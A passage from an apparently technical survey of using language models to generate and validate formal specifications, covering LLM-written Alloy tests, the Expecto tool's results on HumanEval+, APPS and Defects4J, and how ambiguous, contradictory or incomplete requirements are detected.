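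The errors remain correlated partly because the versions in both languages come from the same drafts. When the method accepted a wrong specification, usually none of the drafts had been correct.

### Examples drawn from the request

A model can also read the request and write small examples for the specification to accept or reject. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, tried this with GPT-5 and Alloy, a language that describes systems as sets and relations. Each test describes one small situation in full, such as two people, two courses and a list of who is enrolled in what.

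One requirement is that only students can be enrolled in courses. GPT-5 wrote a positive test in which the only enrolled person is a student, and a negative test in which a professor who isn't a student is enrolled in two courses. The negative test exposes a specification that only requires every student to be enrolled in something. Neither test catches the most common mistake the researchers' own students made, which was to require that no professor be enrolled. In this model, a person can be both a professor and a student, so a test in which such a person is enrolled would reveal the error.

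GPT-5 wrote three positive and three negative tests for each of 43 requirements, and 247 of the 258 tests (96%) were valid. Without solved examples in the prompt, only 46% were valid, mostly because of syntax errors. The tests were then run on thousands of wrong specifications that students had submitted over the years. On average, 38.10% of the wrong specifications for a requirement went undetected with one test of each kind, and 6.43% with five of each kind. These averages leave out requirements for which any test was invalid, so they cover the requirements that GPT-5 handled best.

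Nine of the 30 invalid tests across three runs concerned the requirement that a professor cannot teach colleagues. GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, as many students do, but in the reference it means professors who teach a course together. A correct specification would therefore fail these tests, while one with the same misreading would pass.

Examples can also guide a model while it writes the specification. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) extracts specifications from problem descriptions to use as test oracles. In one problem, the task is to determine whether a single bomb, which clears its row and column, can destroy every wall in a grid. The model first writes a formal outline stating that if the answer is yes, the returned position is valid and a bomb there clears every wall. It then formalises "valid" and "clears every wall" separately.

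After each step, a solver checks the unfinished specification against the user's examples and treats the undefined parts as unknowns. Suppose the model defines row x as valid in a grid with n rows when 0 ≤ x < n. The problem's example places a bomb at row 1 of a grid with one row, and 0 ≤ 1 < 1 is false. No definition of "clears every wall" could make the specification accept this example, so Expecto immediately rejects the definition of a valid row.

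With GPT-4.1 mini and three examples per problem, Expecto wrote correct specifications for 103 of 164 HumanEval+ problems and 59 of 127 harder problems from the APPS collection. The better of the two prompts by Endres and colleagues produced 86 and 24, respectively. The standard for correctness was lenient, since a specification only had to accept all the right outputs and reject more than half of the wrong ones, which Lee and Heo made by shuffling right outputs between inputs.

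What the examples changed is more revealing than the totals:

| Specifications | HumanEval+, no examples | HumanEval+, three examples | APPS, no examples | APPS, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 93 | 103 | 40 | 59 |
| Too strict | 42 | 15 | 54 | 11 |
| Too weak | 24 | 42 | 25 | 51 |
| Both, or unusable | 5 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The examples removed most of the overly strict specifications, but the number of weak ones nearly doubled on HumanEval+ and doubled on APPS. All three examples were right answers, and right answers can expose only specifications that are too strict. A user who wants a complete specification should therefore also supply wrong answers, as in the negative tests of Cunha and Macedo.

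Weak specifications were also the most common result on real software. Lee and Heo applied Expecto to 501 Java methods connected to known bugs in Defects4J. It wrote 42 specifications that accepted all the passing tests and detected the bug, compared with 6 and 14 for the two prompts by Endres and colleagues. Another 401 accepted the passing tests but missed the bug. The specifications in this experiment were not based on documentation alone, because the prompts also contained the method's source code. Lee and Heo warn that a few examples may not capture what the user wants.

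### What the request leaves open

Some requests have no single correct formalisation. The task in HumanEval/154 is to check whether a word or any of its rotations occurs inside another word, but the description does not specify the result when the word to rotate is empty. Most of the valid drafts in ordinary logic returned true in that case, so a vote would have settled the question without anyone noticing it. In the contrapuntal languages, all ten specifications in one language required true, and eight of ten in the other required false. This disagreement exposes the question, so the user can decide it.

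Requests can also contradict themselves. In a study by Shashank, a shop wants free shipping on orders from $50 and a total that never falls when a customer adds an item. With shipping, a $49.99 order costs $54.98, while a $50.00 order costs $50.00, so no program can follow both rules. FCP found this pair of orders before any code existed and asked which rule should give way. Three models that wrote the program directly also identified the conflict, but each resolved it in its own way and wrote tests that its program passed.

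Just noticing such problems may not require a formal tool. Researchers made 60 short requests ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, and a model told to ask questions before coding asked them for about 56. FCP, using the same model, completed reviews of 53 and asked a question backed by a solver for 34. Its advantage is that it can often show the user a specific input for which the choice matters.

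Cases where every model makes the same choice are harder. Another of Shashank's requests concerns a gift card with a $500 limit and a $5 bonus for loading $100 or more. The program must reject a load that would take the card over the limit. Read literally, this rule allows loading $495.01 onto an empty card, even though the bonus then takes the balance over the limit. Both formalisers and all three programs counted the bonus as part of the load and rejected it. Because there was no disagreement, FCP certified all three programs, even though they violated the literal reading. The shared reading is arguably more sensible, but nobody had asked the user which one they meant.

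Shashank then added another formaliser with instructions to adopt whichever reading the others had not chosen, and the false certificates disappeared. This works only if some model has already flagged the phrase as ambiguous. Separating the reader from the judge, as claimcheck does, doesn't catch an assumption that the judge shares with the specification's writer. If the writer takes "colleagues" to mean all other professors, an accurate description of the specification will state that no professor may teach another, and a judge with the same assumption will accept it. Using models from different companies might help, but Shashank used only versions of Claude, so the study doesn't show whether it would.

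A requirement that the user never stated is harder still to find, because every procedure here checks the specification against the request. A tool can sometimes detect the omission if it leaves more than one possible result. FCP detected that the shop's request does not specify how to round half a cent, so one order could cost either 4 or 5 cents. But suppose the owner forgot to mention that coupons don't apply to sale items. The written rules would still give every order a definite price, the back-translation would match the request, independent formalisations would agree, and tests drawn from the request would pass. The owner might notice the omission only on seeing the price of an order that combines a coupon with a sale item.
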